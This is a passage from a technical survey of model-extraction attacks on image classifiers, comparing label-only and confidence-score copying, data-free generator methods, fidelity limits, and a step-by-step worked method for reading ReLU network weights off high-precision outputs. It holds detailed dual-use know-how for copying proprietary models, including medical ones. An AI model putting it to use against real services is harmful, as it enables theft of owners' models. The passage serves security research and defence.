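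Gong and colleagues' tests of the separate stages suggest that the reconstructed images account for less of the improvement over earlier attacks than the researchers claim. Leaving out the queries on these images lowered fidelity by only about 2%, while increasing the number of well-spread public images from 1,000 to 4,000 raised it on MNIST from 80.2% to 89.28%.

Medical images are a harder case, because hospitals keep patients' data confidential. Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, copied a classifier that detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images with 90.16% accuracy. They had 5,000 label-only queries and used frames from public ultrasound videos. Copies with one common architecture gave these results:

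| Choice of queries | Also trained on unqueried frames | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | 66.39% | 71.31% |
| k-Center | no | 71.31% | 68.85% |
| Random | yes | 71.31% | 74.59% |
| k-Center | yes | 72.95% | 80.33% |

Choosing queries with k-Center alone improved accuracy but lowered fidelity, though the differences may not mean much. All these percentages are multiples of 1/122, so the test set probably contained 122 images, and the drop in fidelity corresponds to three images.

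The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports an experiment in which less suitable images gave much worse results. The target classified pathology images with 85.72% accuracy. The copier queried it with everyday photographs and a different kind of medical image, and the copies reached only about 35 to 40% accuracy.

### A hundred real images and 102,400 queries

In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (October 2026), Moshruba and Parsa measured how well a copier does with very little real data but many queries. Each copier had ten real images per class and 102,400 label-only queries, and made all its other inputs by altering the real images. The targets were small convolutional networks that were 98.49% accurate on MNIST, 92.51% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 80.21% on CIFAR-10. The copies had the same architecture as the targets. The table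 shows the copies' fidelity on test images.

| How the copier altered images | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, as in the 2016 attack | 96.1% | 77.5% | 24.4% |
| Several steps away from the target's label | 87.0% | 78.7% | 22.6% |
| Several steps towards a randomly chosen class | 98.4% | 80.7% | 24.9% |
| Random changes in brightness or colour | 83.4% | 72.8% | 30.7% |

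On MNIST, the choice of method for altering images made a 15-percentage-point difference. Steps towards random classes probably worked best because they led to the boundaries of every class, not just the nearest one. On CIFAR-10, all four methods did badly, and the one that ignored the copy's slopes did best. Photographs of animals and vehicles vary much more than handwritten digits, and small changes to 100 of them cover little of that variety.

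Most of the queries improved the copy only slightly. In a separate set of MNIST runs with the 2016 method, fidelity was about 72% after the first 100 labels and 89.8% after 800 queries. The remaining 101,600 queries raised it to 96.3%. The copy that Papernot and colleagues made from 150 MNIST images had started at 24.86% accuracy, so better training of the copy probably accounts for much of the improvement since 2016.

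### Similar data matters more than clever queries

Copying on CIFAR-10 appears to work much better when the copier has suitable images. With 250 queries and the target's 50,000 training images, MixMatch reached a fidelity of 88.79%. The copiers with 100 images sent about 400 times as many queries and reached 31% at best. The comparison is rough, since the targets differed and MixMatch had confidence scores.

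Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, tested the effect of data directly. They gave the copier a random share of the target's training images and varied the size of that share. With 10% of CIFAR-10's training images and no other queries, the copy was 79.21% accurate, and with 50% it was 92.09% accurate, compared with 95.54% for the target. They then let the copier add other images until the number of queries equalled the size of the training set. With labels only, the copies' accuracy was as follows:

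| Share of the training images | Other queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | random noise | 26.43% |
| 1% | house numbers | 68.14% |
| 10% | random noise | 81.31% |

All three copiers sent the same number of queries. Images of house numbers were much more useful than noise, even though the target classified animals and vehicles. The copier with ten times as many real training images did better still, although the rest of its queries were noise. Shafran and colleagues tried various kinds of extra queries, which improved accuracy by up to 50% for a copier with 1% of the training images, but by at most 1.4% for one with half of them.

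They also tested why unrelated images help. They altered the target to give made-up but consistent answers whenever its confidence was low, as it usually is on unfamiliar inputs. The extra queries then lost much of their value, and some copies were worse than they would have been without them. Unrelated images had helped only because the target's answers to them revealed something about how it treats familiar ones. The effect was weaker for a sentence-pair classifier, where the extra text was more like the target's usual inputs.

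Choosing inputs cleverly seems to matter less. Shafran and colleagues cite active-learning research in which the best methods improved CIFAR-10 accuracy by up to 7% when the learner could label 5% of the images, and by up to 5% when it could label 10%. The effect was larger in the 2026 MNIST results, but there the copier made nearly all its inputs rather than choosing among real ones.

Suitable images also make the target less necessary. In experiments by Shafran and colleagues, a copier with enough training images did about as well with their true labels as with the target's answers. Human annotators may provide those labels for less money than the target would. At Amazon's price of four cents per label, labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost $2,400. An attack that has no data and uses 20 million synthetic queries instead would save money only if each query cost less than $0.00012.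 A copier with 3,000 suitable images could pay up to 80 cents per query before exceeding $2,400. For medical images, which need expert annotators, querying the target is more likely to be cheaper.

These findings make published query budgets hard to interpret. A budget of 250 queries leaves out the tens of thousands of unlabelled images on which the copy also trained. A budget may also leave out earlier training. Raj and colleagues, for example, started their final copies from weights already trained on ImageNet. Oliynyk and colleagues found that many papers do not report whether their copies started from pretrained weights. They also point out that a budget is the maximum number of queries the researchers chose to make, and the copy may have stopped improving long before reaching it.

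Oliynyk and colleagues argue that two attacks can be compared fairly only if they assume the same kind of data, the same kind of answer and the same knowledge of the target's architecture. They distinguish 24 combinations of these assumptions. The most common combination covers at most 11 of the 47 papers, and a quarter of the combinations cover none. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries instead of reporting a single final figure. In the MNIST runs from 2026, for example, the final figure alone would not show how much the copier had already achieved with 800 queries.

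### Why trained copies stop short of functional equivalence

Training on the same answers can produce different copies, because it starts from random weights and goes through the data in small batches in random order. Even if the copier fixes the starting weights and the order, the graphics processor can introduce tiny numerical differences that grow during training.

Jagielski and colleagues measured how much this matters. They labelled a set of Fashion-MNIST images with a target and trained copies on those answers, repeating each setting ten times. In some settings, the copies had the same starting weights as the target, the same data order, or both. The researchers then compared the networks' labels on three kinds of input:

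| Inputs | Same start and order | Same order only | Same start only | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Uniformly random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Knowing the target's exact starting weights and data order brought a copy only 0.3 percentage points closer to the target on test images. If two copies trained on identical answers label an input differently, those answers did not determine its label, so any agreement with the target on that input is partly luck. The copies agreed most reliably on typical examples of each class.

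Jagielski and colleagues conclude that a copier who has the target's exact training set still cannot get beyond about 93.4% fidelity. That limit applies to this dataset and training method, and other experiments have exceeded it on easier tasks, with 98.4% on MNIST, for example. A copier can also send more queries than the target had training images, which would resolve some of the remaining disagreements between the copy's labels and the target's. But more queries of the same kind would do little to improve fidelity on inputs unlike any the copier has tried.

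A copy can match the target on every query and still differ from it elsewhere. Suppose the target is a network with one input, f(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 2), and the copier queries only values between 0 and 1. The second neuron is inactive on all of them, so the copy g(x) = ReLU(x) matches every answer, and more training on values in that range can't reveal the missing neuron. At x = 3, the target returns 8 and the copy returns 3. *SoK* notes the same problem with decision trees, where a copy can score well on natural test data and still miss whole branches. Earlier work it describes therefore also tested copies on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space.

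Moshruba and Parsa (2026) measured agreement on both test images and random inputs. Their best MNIST copy agreed with its target on 98.4% of test images but only 62.1% of random inputs. The same method gave 80.7% and 66.6% for Fashion-MNIST, and 24.9% and 60.3% for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 copy had clearly not learned to classify photographs as its target did, so its higher agreement on random inputs may simply mean that both networks put most of those inputs into the same few classes. Agreement on random inputs should therefore also be interpreted cautiously, especially since it varied by up to 18 percentage points between runs.

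Fidelity is also limited when the target's answers vary at random. Moshruba and Parsa also copied spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Their spiking targets converted the brightness of each pixel into random pulses, so the same image could get different labels from one query to the next. On random inputs, the MNIST version gave its most common label only 63.6% of the time, and no copy could be expected to agree with it more often than that. A copy made with the 2016 method agreed with it 37.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the copy of the ordinary target. As a share of the possible maximum, however, the two results were almost identical, at 59.5% and 60.0%.

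Randomness does not fully explain why the copy of the spiking target had lower fidelity on MNIST. The target returned its most common label for a test image 99.7% of the time, yet the copy's fidelity was 90.3%, compared with 96.1% for the copy of the ordinary target. Sending every input five times and keeping the most frequent label left fidelity almost unchanged, at 90.2%. Moshruba and Parsa found no such gap on the other two datasets and did not identify its cause.

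## How much do confidence scores help a trained copy?

Copies trained on confidence scores are usually more accurate than copies trained on labels, but the gain is smaller than the extra bits in each answer would suggest. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, scores added about 4 percentage points of accuracy when the copier queried with real photographs, and 13 when it queried with altered versions of a few images. Scores also seem to help more when the target has hundreds of classes, and when the copier has no suitable images and must generate them.

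### What the wrong classes reveal

Suppose a ten-class target receives a photograph of a cat. The table shows its answer as a label, as scores and, in the last column, as softened scores, which are explained below.

| Class | Label | Score | Softened score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Dog | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Frog | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Bird | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Deer | 0 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
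| Horse | 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Airplane | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Automobile, ship, truck | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The copier learns from the label only that cat came first. The scores also rank the wrong classes, with dog a close second and the vehicles near zero, and roughly indicate how near the photograph is to a decision boundary. The cat logit is only ln(0.52/0.33) ≈ 0.45 above the dog logit, so a small change to the picture might change the answer to "dog". A photograph with scores of 0.97 for cat and 0.01 for dog would get the same label, but its gap would be about 4.6.

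Training directly uses these differences. The cross-entropy loss for one image is −Σₖ yₖ log fₖ, where yₖ is the target's answer for class k and fₖ is the copy's score. Lowering this loss pushes the copy's logit for each class up or down in proportion to yₖ − fₖ. Suppose the copy currently gives the photograph 0.60 for cat, 0.10 for dog and 0.10 for truck. Training on the label pushes cat up by 0.40 and pushes dog and truck down by 0.10 each, as if they were equally wrong. Training on the scores pushes cat down by 0.08, dog up by 0.23 and truck down by 0.10. Training on the label also keeps pushing cat up until its score reaches 1, so the copy becomes certain about an image on which the target was nearly undecided.

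Training on another model's probabilities is called distillation, which Jagielski and colleagues credit to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. The copier can also soften the scores with a temperature T, by raising every score to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The last column of the table uses T = 2, which means taking square roots before rescaling. Softening gives the small scores more weight in the loss, but it adds no information and cannot restore a score that was rounded to zero.

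### The same queries with less detailed answers

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, copied image classifiers by sending them photographs from large public collections and training on all the scores. They assumed that the copier did not know the target's architecture, its training data or even what its classes meant. The preprint of the same work, *Knockoff Nets* (2018), gives these accuracies after 60,000 queries with randomly chosen ImageNet photographs:

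| Target's task | Classes | Target | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 256 | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| Bird species | 200 | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| Indoor scenes | 67 | 74.9% | 66.5% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 58.1% | 47.7% |

Only about 1% of the 200 bird species are among ImageNet's classes, so nearly all the photographs showed something else. The copy still named the right species in 68.0% of the test images. The scores for wrong classes probably explain much of this accuracy. The target has to divide its probability among 200 birds even when the picture shows a chair, and how it does so reveals something about the shapes and colours it associates with each species.

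The researchers then made the 256-class target's answers less detailed. The ratios below appear to compare each copy's accuracy with that of a copy trained on the full scores.

| Answer | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label only | 0.76–0.84 |
| Two highest scores | 0.91 |
| Five highest scores | 0.96 |
| All scores, two decimals | 0.99 |

If a copy trained on full scores is right on 75% of test images, a copy trained only on labels is right on 57 to 63%. That range covers every query budget tested, so sending more queries did not close the gap. Returning just the two highest scores closed about half of it. Rounding the scores to two decimals made almost no difference, although it distorts the equations used to solve for weights. Training requires only approximate values for the larger scores and can average out small errors over thousands of images.

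*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* gives a more recent comparison for a CIFAR-10 target. The table shows the accuracy of copies trained in the ordinary way. In the first row, the copier chose photographs as in *Knockoff Nets*. In the second, the copier made inputs from a small set of real images, using a variant of Papernot and colleagues' 2016 method.

| Queries | All scores | Rounded scores | Labels |
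|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 87.32% | 86.91% | 83.51% |
| Altered images | 75.50% | 73.38% | 62.55% |

The copy did 3.8 percentage points worse with labels than with scores when photographs were used, and 13.0 points worse when altered images were used. One likely reason for the larger drop is that small alterations often leave the label unchanged, so many label-only answers give the copier no new information, while the scores change a little with every alteration.

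Part of the gap also comes from how the copier trains. With another procedure in the same comparison, the smoothing attack, copies made with photographs reached 87.86% from scores and 86.16% from labels, a difference of only 1.7 points. The label-trained copy was within about a point of what ordinary training achieved with full scores.

### When a network invents the inputs

A copier with no images can always send random noise, and for easy tasks this works surprisingly well. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, copied a classifier of house numbers (SVHN) with over 84% accuracy using nothing else. For CIFAR-10, they needed better inputs. Both they and Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, trained a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image. The method alternates between two kinds of training:

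1. The copier sends generated images to the target and trains the copy to reduce its disagreement with the target's scores.
2. The copier trains the generator to increase that disagreement, so that the next images show up what the copy has not yet learned.

To train the generator, the copier needs to know how the disagreement would change if each pixel changed. The disagreement depends on both networks. The copier can calculate the copy's slopes but not the target's, so it estimates the combined slope from queries. It takes a generated image x, moves it a tiny distance ε in a random direction u, and measures the disagreement L before and after:

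slope ≈ d · [L(x + εu) − L(x)] / ε · u

Here d is the number of values in the image. Averaging over several directions gives a better estimate. The copier then passes the result back through the generator, whose weights it knows. Kariyappa and colleagues point out that it is better to estimate the slope at the image than at the generator's weights, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while a generator can have millions of weights.

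Truong and colleagues found that a very crude estimate of the slope was enough. With one random direction per image, their copy reached 85% accuracy after about 10 million queries. With ten directions, it needed 20 million, because only 31% of the queries went directly into training the copy, down from 71%. A single direction out of 3,072 dimensions gives a poor estimate of the true slope, but it does show whether moving that way increases the disagreement. When the researchers reversed the direction at random half the time, the copy's accuracy never rose above 20%.

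How the copier used the scores also mattered a great deal. Truong and colleagues converted them into approximate logits by taking logarithms and subtracting the average for each image. This works because the real logits of the three architectures they checked averaged almost exactly zero. Training the copy to match these logits gave 88.1% accuracy. Accuracy was 73.2% without subtracting the average, and 76.7% with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual loss for distillation. They attribute the last result to gradients that shrink as the copy approaches the target, which leaves the generator with little to learn from.

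The copy that reached 88.1% accuracy took 20 million queries, and its target was 95.5% accurate. With 30 million queries, accuracy rose only to 89.9%. The house-number model was much easier to copy. After 2 million queries, its copy was 95.2% accurate, compared with 96.2% for the target. These counts exclude the queries used to find good training settings.

How well MAZE works is disputed. Kariyappa and colleagues reported copies with 91 to 99% of their targets' accuracy on four datasets, including CIFAR-10. When Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce the method, their CIFAR-10 copy reached 45.6% accuracy, or 48% of the target's, while their house-number copy reached 95% of its target's. Kariyappa and colleagues had declined to share their code with them, so the poor CIFAR-10 result may come from details missing from the paper. Kariyappa and colleagues also tested a version that starts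 with a small set of real images, such as 100. It needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries, and the copies had 97 to 100% of their targets' accuracy.

Inventing images is expensive because it takes so many queries. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that these two methods need millions of queries, while *Knockoff Nets* needs only thousands. *Knockoff Nets* gives one to two dollars per thousand queries as a typical price for image services. At that price, 60,000 queries would cost $60 to $120, and 20 million would cost $20,000 to $40,000. For *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy and colleagues spent $30 on copying a commercial service that returned facial attributes with probabilities, and their copies achieved 76 to 82% of its performance.

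Real images can also give better results than generated ones. When Truong and colleagues queried their CIFAR-10 target with photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, the copy was 93.5% accurate. It reached at most 66.6% with images of house numbers and 37.2% with handwritten digits. A generator is therefore most useful when the copier can't find images similar to the target's usual inputs.

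### What replaces the gradient when only labels come back

The slope estimate is a finite difference, so it fails if the target returns only labels. In *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) use the copy's slopes instead and no longer train the generator to seek disagreement.

One of their generator's two other aims is to make images that resemble a reference set. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from reference images, and the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as reference images. The reference set can be unrelated photographs, or even 50,000 computer-drawn pictures of triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles.

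The other aim is to cover all the classes evenly. The copier averages the copy's scores for each class j over a batch of generated images to get αⱼ, then trains the generator to lower Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ. This sum is lowest when all the averages are equal. With two classes, averages of 0.5 and 0.5 give −0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give −0.33. Because αⱼ comes from the copy, the copier can calculate the slopes without querying the target. The copy's scores are unreliable at first but improve as it learns. Sanyal and colleagues report that adding this aim raised the copy's accuracy by about 6%.

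They also made a version that trains the copy on scores, using Truong and colleagues' logit loss. Both versions attacked a CIFAR-10 target that was 95.59% accurate.

| Reference images | Labels, 8 million queries | Scores, 20 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes | 84.51% | 91.24% |
| Photographs, 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.53% | 90.88% |
| Photographs, 40 CIFAR-100 classes | 92.06% | 93.96% |

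The two columns differ in the number of queries and the loss as well as in the type of answer, so the scores may not explain the whole difference. The extra queries probably explain little of it, because in a separate test on a smaller CIFAR-10 target, the label-trained copy stopped improving within 8 million queries. As in the comparison with photographs and altered images, scores helped least when the copier had the most varied real images.

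The label-trained copy made with drawn shapes reached 84.51%, which was also higher than the 76.7% that Truong and colleagues got from scores with an unsuitable loss. Better methods have since made labels much more useful. Sanyal and colleagues report that an earlier label-only method used 4 billion queries to produce a CIFAR-10 copy with 50.18% accuracy. Their own attack, on a target of similar accuracy, used 8 million queries and produced a copy with 85.92% accuracy.

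Labels were less effective when there were more classes and no real images. For a CIFAR-100 target with 78.52% accuracy, 10 million labels gave a copy with 72.83% accuracy when the reference set was CIFAR-10 photographs, but only 43.56% when it was drawn shapes. Sanyal and colleagues cite an earlier method, DeGAN, which trained on scores and also had access to the target's gradients. With CIFAR-10 photographs, its copy reached 75.62%, only 2.8 points more than the label-trained one. They give no score-trained result for drawn shapes, so the experiment does not show how much scores would have reduced the drop in accuracy.

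Sanyal and colleagues' 91.24% result comes from the version of their method trained on scores, but *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* lists it under the name of their label-only method. That listing makes labels look almost as good as scores, even without real images. The same table includes two newer score-based attacks on CIFAR-10 targets. The DualCOS (2024) copy reached 94.86%, compared with the target's 95.54%, and the E3 (2025) copy reached 94.01%, compared with 95.94%. The table gives no query budget for either attack.

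### An experiment in which labels did slightly better

The survey's experiment on pathology images, in which the copier had only unsuitable images to send, points the other way. The copy trained on labels was more accurate than the one trained on scores, but the survey gives two sets of figures:

| Where the figures appear | Scores | Labels | Lead for labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 37.06% | 40.15% | 3.1 points |
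| Table | 34.69% | 36.32% | 1.6 points |

The survey's next experiment starts from a model with 36.32% accuracy, which suggests that the table is correct. The two figures for the label-trained copy differ by 3.8 points, which is more than its lead over the score-trained copy under either figure. The target model was also unusual, because the researchers had deliberately added 50 corrupted images to its training data, and its accuracy had fallen from 93.64% to 85.72%. Both copies were far below even 85.72%, so neither had learned much of the task.

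Labels might plausibly be better in some cases. When an image is unlike anything in the target's training data, its scores may be partly arbitrary, and a copy trained to reproduce them may learn things that don't help on ordinary inputs. A label leaves out most of this arbitrary detail. But the bird classifier in *Knockoff Nets* also received mostly unrelated images, and its copy did well with scores. Without repeated runs that vary only the type of answer, the pathology result is weak evidence that scores can do harm, though it shows that they don't guarantee a better copy.

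### Confidence as something to copy

Scores are also less useful when the target is confident about everything. Orekondy and colleagues tested an adaptive method that used the target's scores to decide which kinds of photograph to send next. When the pool of photographs included the bird classifier's own training images, this method matched random selection with 10,000 queries instead of 60,000. It gave no such advantage with the diabetic eye disease classifier. The researchers attribute this to that classifier's confident answers on all images.

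Most of these experiments measure only accuracy, which depends only on which class the copy scores highest. Jagielski and colleagues note that a copy that closely reproduces the target's confidence scores also helps an attacker find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Two copies with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how closely they match those scores. In the cat example, the target gave cat a score of 0.52, but a copy trained on the label could give it 0.99 and still count as correct.

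## How can the weights of a ReLU network be read off its outputs?

If a target network returns its raw outputs at high precision, a copier can calculate its weights instead of training a copy to imitate it. The slope of a ReLU network changes only at critical points, where a neuron switches on or off, and the copier can calculate that neuron's weights from the change. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues used this method to make a copy of a network with 100,480 weights, and the copy's outputs all matched the target's to within about 0.00000004.

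For a network with one hidden layer, the method has five steps:

1. Search along a line through the input space for places where the slope changes.
2. Measure the slope on both sides of each one and subtract.
3. Read off the ratios of the neuron's weights and calculate its bias.
4. Work out on which side the neuron is active.
5. Solve for the output layer.

If there are more hidden layers, the copier removes the layer just recovered and starts again on the next one.

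### Searching a line for kinks

The following target has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4)

The copier knows that there are two hidden neurons but none of the numbers in the formula. Suppose the copier sets x₂ to 1 and varies x₁, which we can call t. The two pre-activations are then 2t − 2 and t − 3, and the output has three straight pieces:

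| Range of t | Active neurons | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | first | 6t − 6 | 6 |
| above 3 | both | 5t − 3 | 5 |

The slope changes at (1, 1), a critical point of the first neuron, and at (3, 1), a critical point of the second. Along any line, a first-layer neuron's pre-activation is a linear function of t, so it equals zero exactly once unless the line runs parallel to the neuron's critical points. One long random line therefore crosses a critical point of every neuron in a one-hidden-layer network.

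To find the kinks, the copier estimates the slope at each end of an interval from pairs of nearby queries. If the two slopes differ, the interval contains at least one kink. Each halving of the interval then gives one more bit of a kink's position.

Jagielski and colleagues found a faster way to locate a kink. Between t = 0 and t = 2, the output starts at 0 with slope 0 and ends at 6 with slope 6. If the interval contains only one kink, the line from the left, y = 0, and the line from the right, y = 6t − 6, must meet at that kink. They meet at t = 1, where y = 0. The copier queries t = 1 and gets 0 as predicted, so it has located the kink with a handful of queries.

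This check can go wrong when the interval contains more than one kink. Between t = 0 and t = 4, the line from the right is y = 5t − 3, which meets y = 0 at t = 0.6. The target's output at 0.6 is also 0, so the check passes even though there is no kink there. The copier would notice the mistake in the next step, because the slope is the same on both sides of 0.6. If the second neuron's outgoing weight were +1 instead of −1, the lines would meet at t ≈ 1.29, where the target returns 1.71 instead of the predicted 0, so the copier would know to split the interval. Carlini and colleagues report that the check rarely passes wrongly in practice.

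### From slopes to weights

A network with one hidden layer and one output has the form

f(x) = Σₖ wₖ·ReLU(aₖ·x + bₖ) + c

where aₖ is the weight vector of neuron k, bₖ is its bias and wₖ is its outgoing weight. An active neuron adds wₖaₖ to the slope, and an inactive one adds nothing. Now take two points on either side of a critical point of neuron i, so close together that no other neuron switches between them. All the other neurons contribute equally to both slopes, so they cancel in the subtraction. What remains is wᵢaᵢ or −wᵢaᵢ, depending on the direction of the crossing.

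At (1, 1), the slope in the two input directions changes from (0, 0) to (6, −3). The difference is three times the first neuron's weight vector, (2, −1). The copier cannot separate the factor of 3 from the weights, but a neuron's scale is arbitrary, so the ratio 2 : −1 is enough. At (3, 1), the slope changes from (6, −3) to (5, −4). The difference, (−1, −1), gives the ratio 1 : 1.

A neuron's pre-activation is zero at a critical point x, so its bias is b = −a·x, where a is its weight vector. With weights (2, −1), the critical point (1, 1) gives b = −(2 − 1) = −1. With weights (1, 1), the critical point (3, 1) gives b = −4.

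In practice, Jagielski and colleagues measure the change in slope separately for each input, by stepping a short distance forwards and backwards from the kink. At (1, 1), lowering x₁ by 0.01 leaves the output at 0, and raising it by 0.01 raises the output by 0.06, so the slope goes from 0 to 6, a change of 6. Lowering x₂ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, and raising it by 0.01 leaves the output at 0, so the slope goes from −3 to 0, a change of 3. These changes give the ratio of the weights as 2 : 1, without the minus sign, because the slope increases at the kink whether the neuron switches on as the input rises, as with x₁, or as it falls, as with x₂.

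To recover the minus sign, the copier changes both inputs together. Raising both by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, and lowering both leaves it at 0, so the slope changes by 3. Weights with the same sign would give a change of 6 + 3 = 9, so these two have opposite signs. Comparing every weight with the first in this way roughly doubles the number of queries.

The copier could avoid this extra test by moving to one side of the kink and measuring all the slopes there. Carlini and colleagues chose not to, because the measuring step would have to be much smaller than the step to the side, and very small steps make the measurements less precise.

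### Which side is the neuron active on?

The copier now has each neuron's signature but not its sign. The weights (2, −1) with bias −1 and the weights (−2, 1) with bias 1 have the same critical points, and the changes in slope cannot distinguish them. The reason is the identity

ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z)

which holds because one of the two ReLU terms is always zero. Applying it to the first neuron turns the target into

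f(x) = 6x₁ − 3x₂ − 3 + 3·ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ + 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4)

A reversed neuron plus a linear term can produce the same outputs as the original neuron. The linear term has the same slope everywhere, so it cancels when the copier subtracts the slope on one side of a kink from the slope on the other. Near (1, 1), the neuron may be adding (6, −3) to the slope on one side. Or a reversed neuron may be adding (−6, 3) on the other side, while other neurons add (6, −3) on both sides. In a large network, many other neurons are active near any kink, so the copier can't rule out the second explanation from the slopes there alone.

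Jagielski and colleagues settle the question by controlling each neuron separately. The copier first finds an input at which both pre-activations are zero, which here is (5/3, 7/3). Next comes a direction that raises the first neuron's pre-activation by 1 without affecting the second. For weights (2, −1) and (1, 1), that direction is (1/3, −1/3). Three queries then reveal the sign:

| Input | First pre-activation, if the sign is right | Target's output |
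|---|---|---|
| (5/3, 7/3) | 0 | 0 |
| one step forwards, (2, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| one step backwards, (4/3, 8/3) | −1 | 0 |

The output changes on the step that should activate the neuron, so the sign is right. If the copier had guessed (−2, 1), it would have expected the neuron to activate at (4/3, 8/3). The output stays at 0 there, so the copier would have reversed the guess.

This test needs a layer with at least as many inputs as neurons, since otherwise the copier cannot change one pre-activation while holding the others fixed. When a layer has more neurons than inputs, Carlini and colleagues collect many critical points of one neuron in the next layer, then try every combination of signs. Under the right combination, a single set of weights and one bias make that neuron's pre-activation zero at all of these points. Each guess takes computing time but no further queries. A layer of 20 neurons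 has about a million combinations, but a layer of 128 has about 3 × 10³⁸, too many to try. Later methods recover signs without this exponential search.

Occasionally, more than one combination of signs is correct. For example, with a single input x, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) equals 1 + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x) for every x, because reversing the two neurons leaves linear terms that cancel except for a constant. Such cases may explain why Carlini and colleagues found that some of their copies agreed with the target almost perfectly even though no reordering and rescaling of the neurons made the weights match.

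The copier now has only the output layer left to recover. It can calculate the hidden neurons' outputs, and the target's output is a linear function of them. At (0, 0) both neurons are inactive and the target returns 0, so the output bias c is 0. At (2, 1) the hidden outputs are 2 and 0 and the target returns 6, so w₁ = 3. At (4, 1) they are 6 and 1 and the target returns 17, so w₂ = 17 − 18 = −1.

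### From gradients to ordinary queries

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, worked out this approach for a target that returns its gradient (its slope with respect to each input) along with its output. They were motivated by tools that explain an image classifier's decision by showing how strongly each pixel affects it. The simplest of these explanations is the gradient.

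Milli and colleagues' algorithm copies a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of h neurons and no biases. It assumes that the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, so h is at most d. It searches a random line for kinks and, at each one, subtracts the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other. They proved that the chance that a given neuron's kink is more than a distance l from the line's starting point, measured in t, is at most 2/(πl). For 128 neurons and l = 128², the chance that any kink lies farther out than l is at most about 0.5%.

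To determine the signs, the algorithm includes both versions of each neuron, ReLU(z·x) and ReLU(−z·x), and solves 2h linear equations for their coefficients. The wrong version of each neuron gets a coefficient of zero. In total, the algorithm needs on the order of h·log h queries, regardless of the number of inputs d. This is close to the minimum, because the target has dh + h weights and each gradient contains only d numbers.

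Milli and colleagues also used gradients to train copies, by penalising differences between the copy's gradients and the target's. This works for any architecture, but the copies are only approximate. A convolutional network for MNIST digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary ones. For two much larger networks trained on CIFAR-10, gradients reduced the queries needed for 75% accuracy by a factor of about ten. Averaging the gradients over noisy versions of the input, as some explanation tools do, gave almost no protection. *SoK* describes a later attack, MEGEX, that uses such gradients in data-free extraction, so the copier doesn't have to estimate them through repeated queries.

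If the copier can't query gradients, it can estimate each one from differences between outputs. Milli and colleagues proved that, assuming perfect arithmetic, these estimates are exact when the steps are too small for any neuron to switch on or off. Each gradient then takes about d queries, so the total number of queries rises to the order of dh·log h. Jagielski and colleagues removed the log h factor by measuring only the slope along the line, which takes two queries, while searching for a kink. They measure the slopes in all d directions only after finding one.

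Jagielski and colleagues also made the attack work in practice. They copied networks trained on MNIST, using logits returned as 64-bit numbers, and averaged the results over five attacks:

| Parameters | Queries | Fidelity on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 150,000 | 100% |
| 25,000 | 300,000 | 100% |
| 50,000 | 600,000 | 100% |
| 100,000 | 1.2 million | 99.98% |

At every size, the attack takes about 12 queries per parameter. It doesn't depend on what the target was trained to do, and it worked about as well on networks trained on CIFAR-10. Those networks had a single fully connected hidden layer and classified only 29% to 46% of images correctly.

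The remaining disagreements came from the roughly one in 10,000 slope measurements that were wrong. Such an error made one of the neuron's weights wrong, and also the bias, because the copier calculates the bias from the weights. A wrong weight has little effect when the input it multiplies is near zero, but a wrong bias shifts the pre-activation on every input.

To repair the damage, Jagielski and colleagues kept the recovered first-layer weights and trained the rest, including a correction to each bias. In their worst case, this raised the fidelity of a copy with 128 hidden neurons from 80% to 99.75%. A single run at 80% is hard to reconcile with the 99.98% average they report for networks of that size, so the worst case presumably came from a separate run. The repair let them copy networks with 200,000 and 400,000 parameters with 99.95% and 99.31% fidelity.

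### More than one hidden layer

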